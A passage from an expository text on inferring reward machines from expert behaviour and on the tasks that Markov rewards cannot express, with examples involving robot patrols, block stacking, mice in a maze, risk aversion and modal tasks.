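where π* is the expert's policy and u(σ) is the machine state that σ leads to. The learner can observe the left side but not u(σ).

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy, so no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish them. Behaviour therefore leaves more ambiguity than recorded rewards do. For example, adding 5 to every reward in a task that never ends raises the value of all policies equally, so the expert would behave as before even though the recorded rewards would show the change.

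The learner searches for a machine with a satisfiability solver, starting with one machine state and adding more until the solver finds a solution. The formula requires two label sequences to end in different machine states if the expert behaves differently after them in the same place. This requirement replaces the constraints on rewards. Once the solver has found the transitions, a separate calculation finds rewards that would make the expert's behaviour optimal.

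Shehab and colleagues point out that finding the transitions requires only that the expert's choices depend on the current place and the state of some reward machine; the expert need not be optimal. An expert who alternated between doors on successive trips for variety would violate this assumption if the true machine's state didn't depend on which door was used. The inferred machine would then need extra states unrelated to the task.

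Calculating the rewards requires the stronger assumption that the expert maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. If this is false, the machine can have the right transitions but misleading rewards.

With the exact policy, the method recovered the patrol machine on a 4 × 4 grid from sequences of up to six labels, although the theoretical guarantee requires sequences of up to 256. The solver returned six solutions, which differed only in the names of the machine states.

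The result for a block-stacking task was less informative. A robot has to build one stack and then another without building a forbidden stack. It earns 1 at every step from success onwards, while building the forbidden stack earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so the expert acts at random. The true machine has four states, but the method found a three-state machine that explains the same behaviour by putting success and failure in the same state. Such a machine can still favour success by giving it a single reward of about 100, which equals the value of 1 at every step when γ = 0.99. But a reader could not tell from the machine's state whether the robot had succeeded or failed.

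### Learning from a limited number of demonstrations

In practice, the learner estimates the expert's policy by counting actions, so small differences may be due to chance. Shehab and colleagues therefore separate two label sequences only if the expert's behaviour differs significantly in a statistical test. At their usual 5% threshold, if an expert in the corridor always goes left before fetching coffee and always goes right afterwards, nine visits to the hall in each situation are needed to detect the difference. If the expert went left 60% of the time in one situation and 50% in the other, the test would require nearly 900 visits in each.

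Some false differences will remain. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, between 1.4% and 1.9% of the differences were false, and no machine could satisfy every difference. Shehab and colleagues then used a solver that satisfies as many as possible. It found the same two machines as when they removed the false differences by hand.

In the task with the forbidden stack, adding demonstrations did not narrow the solutions to one. Four remained after 1,000 demonstrations and after a million. Some of these differed only in the names of their states, so there were really two different machines. One of them stays in the same state when the robot builds the forbidden stack. Ruling it out would take a particular sequence of moves after the stack is built, which an expert acting at random rarely produces.

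Shehab and colleagues also applied the method to 200 recorded trajectories of thirsty mice in a maze. It found a two-state machine in which the mice look for water and, once they have found it, explore or go home. This agrees with earlier studies of the mice's behaviour. However, the inferred rewards explained little of what the mice did. The policy they imply differed from the observed one by 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a policy of acting at random. Animals may not follow the assumed model of behaviour, and the data did not cover most of the maze.

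### Learning the labels as well

Shehab and colleagues (2026) also infer the event labels. The learner compares the expert's behaviour after sequences of environment states rather than sequences of labels, and the solver assigns a label to every state while it searches for the machine's transitions.

The number of sequence pairs to compare grows very quickly with their length. For the patrol, sequences of up to nine states gave 414 million pairs with different behaviour, which took up about 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues reduce this by choosing which longer sequences to compare. They start with sequences of up to six states, which leave 1,152 possible solutions. They then look for a pair of longer sequences that lead to the same machine state in about half of a sample of these solutions and to different states in the rest. If the expert behaves differently after the two sequences, every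 solution that gives them the same state is wrong.

With samples of 200 solutions, 29 of 30 trials found the correct machine and labels, though the names could differ, by the time sequences reached 13 states. Random questions left an average of 378 solutions. Choosing the questions also cut the total running time from about two hours to one.

The method assumes access to an optimal expert's exact policy, including what the expert would do after rare histories. Recovering the transitions and labels requires only that behaviour depend on the place and the machine state, but the method allows no exceptions. If an expert went left 60% of the time after one history and 61% after another for reasons unrelated to the task, the solver would have to assign the two histories to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues leave estimating the policy from a finite set of trajectories to future work.

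### Intentions beyond finite memory

Some intentions do not correspond to any reward machine, because they require counting without an upper limit. Suppose a café robot should earn 1 at closing time if it has brought back every cup it took out. If the data include up to ten missing cups, the smallest consistent machine has at least 11 states, and none represents an 11th missing cup. The deepening search can fit any finite dataset of this kind, but it will never find the general rule. The limit comes from the machine's finite memory, since a program with an unlimited counter could apply the rule and still give ordinary numerical rewards.

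*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that reward machines also cannot express requirements about infinite sequences. One example is "keep returning to the charger for ever". A machine could give a reward of 1 for every step that ends at the charger, but the discounted return would not rank behaviour correctly. With γ = 0.9, a robot that spends its first ten steps there and never returns gets about 6.5, while one that visits on every tenth step for ever gets about 0.6.

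### Risk, trade-offs and possibilities

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine other kinds of task that Markov rewards cannot express. They define a task as a ranking of all policies, one of the definitions Abel and colleagues used. They consider requiring only that a reward produce the right optimal policy too weak, because learning algorithms often fail to find that policy in complex environments.

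One such task is to avoid risk. A person might prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble has a higher average. Economists often model this by applying a function such as the square root to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that this cannot turn one Markov reward into another. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns must satisfy

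G₁ = bG₂ + a, with b > 0.

A square root does not have this form, except in trivial cases.

The best choice can depend on what the agent has already earned. Before it has earned anything, the certain reward is better, since √5 ≈ 2.24 is more than the gamble's average of ½√11 ≈ 1.66. After it has earned 100, the gamble is better, since its average of ½√111 + ½√100 ≈ 10.27 is more than √105 ≈ 10.25.

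A reward machine can track the total reward and give its square root as the reward at the end of the episode. This works if episodes have a maximum length and there are finitely many possible rewards, though the machine may be very large. With discounting, it would also have to count steps and increase the final reward to compensate. Scalar (single-number) rewards can therefore express risk aversion, although Markov rewards cannot. Skalse and Abate point out that in a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one possible history, a Markov reward can apply any function to the return. That reward may not work in a different environment.

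Risk aversion can also cause errors in inverse reinforcement learning. If a cautious expert turns down the gamble, a learner that assumes the expert maximises average reward will infer that the prize is worth less than 10.

Some trade-offs between goals cannot be expressed by any scalar reward, even one that depends on the whole history. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can express a trade-off only if the trade-off amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose a robot can make one delivery per episode, to either the east office or the west office, and its owner wants to maximize the average number of deliveries to the worse-served office. Choosing an office at random is better than always choosing the same one. But any scalar reward gives the random policy the average of the scores for always choosing east and always choosing west, so it cannot rank the random policy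 above both.

An instruction can also concern what an agent is able to do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". They call such tasks modal, and prove that a Markov reward can express any modal task in a single known environment. However, no Markov reward can express a modal task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

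Memory does not remove this limit. Suppose entering a room earns 1, but the designer wants to subtract 2 if the door locks behind the agent. An agent that enters and stays inside has the same history whether or not the door locks, and so does an agent that stays outside. Any reward that depends only on history must therefore rank these two policies the same way in both cases, although entering is a mistake only when the door locks. If someone recorded the designer's rewards in a building where the door locks, a learner could correctly infer a reward of −1 for entering the room, but the inferred machine would still give −1 after someone removed the lock.
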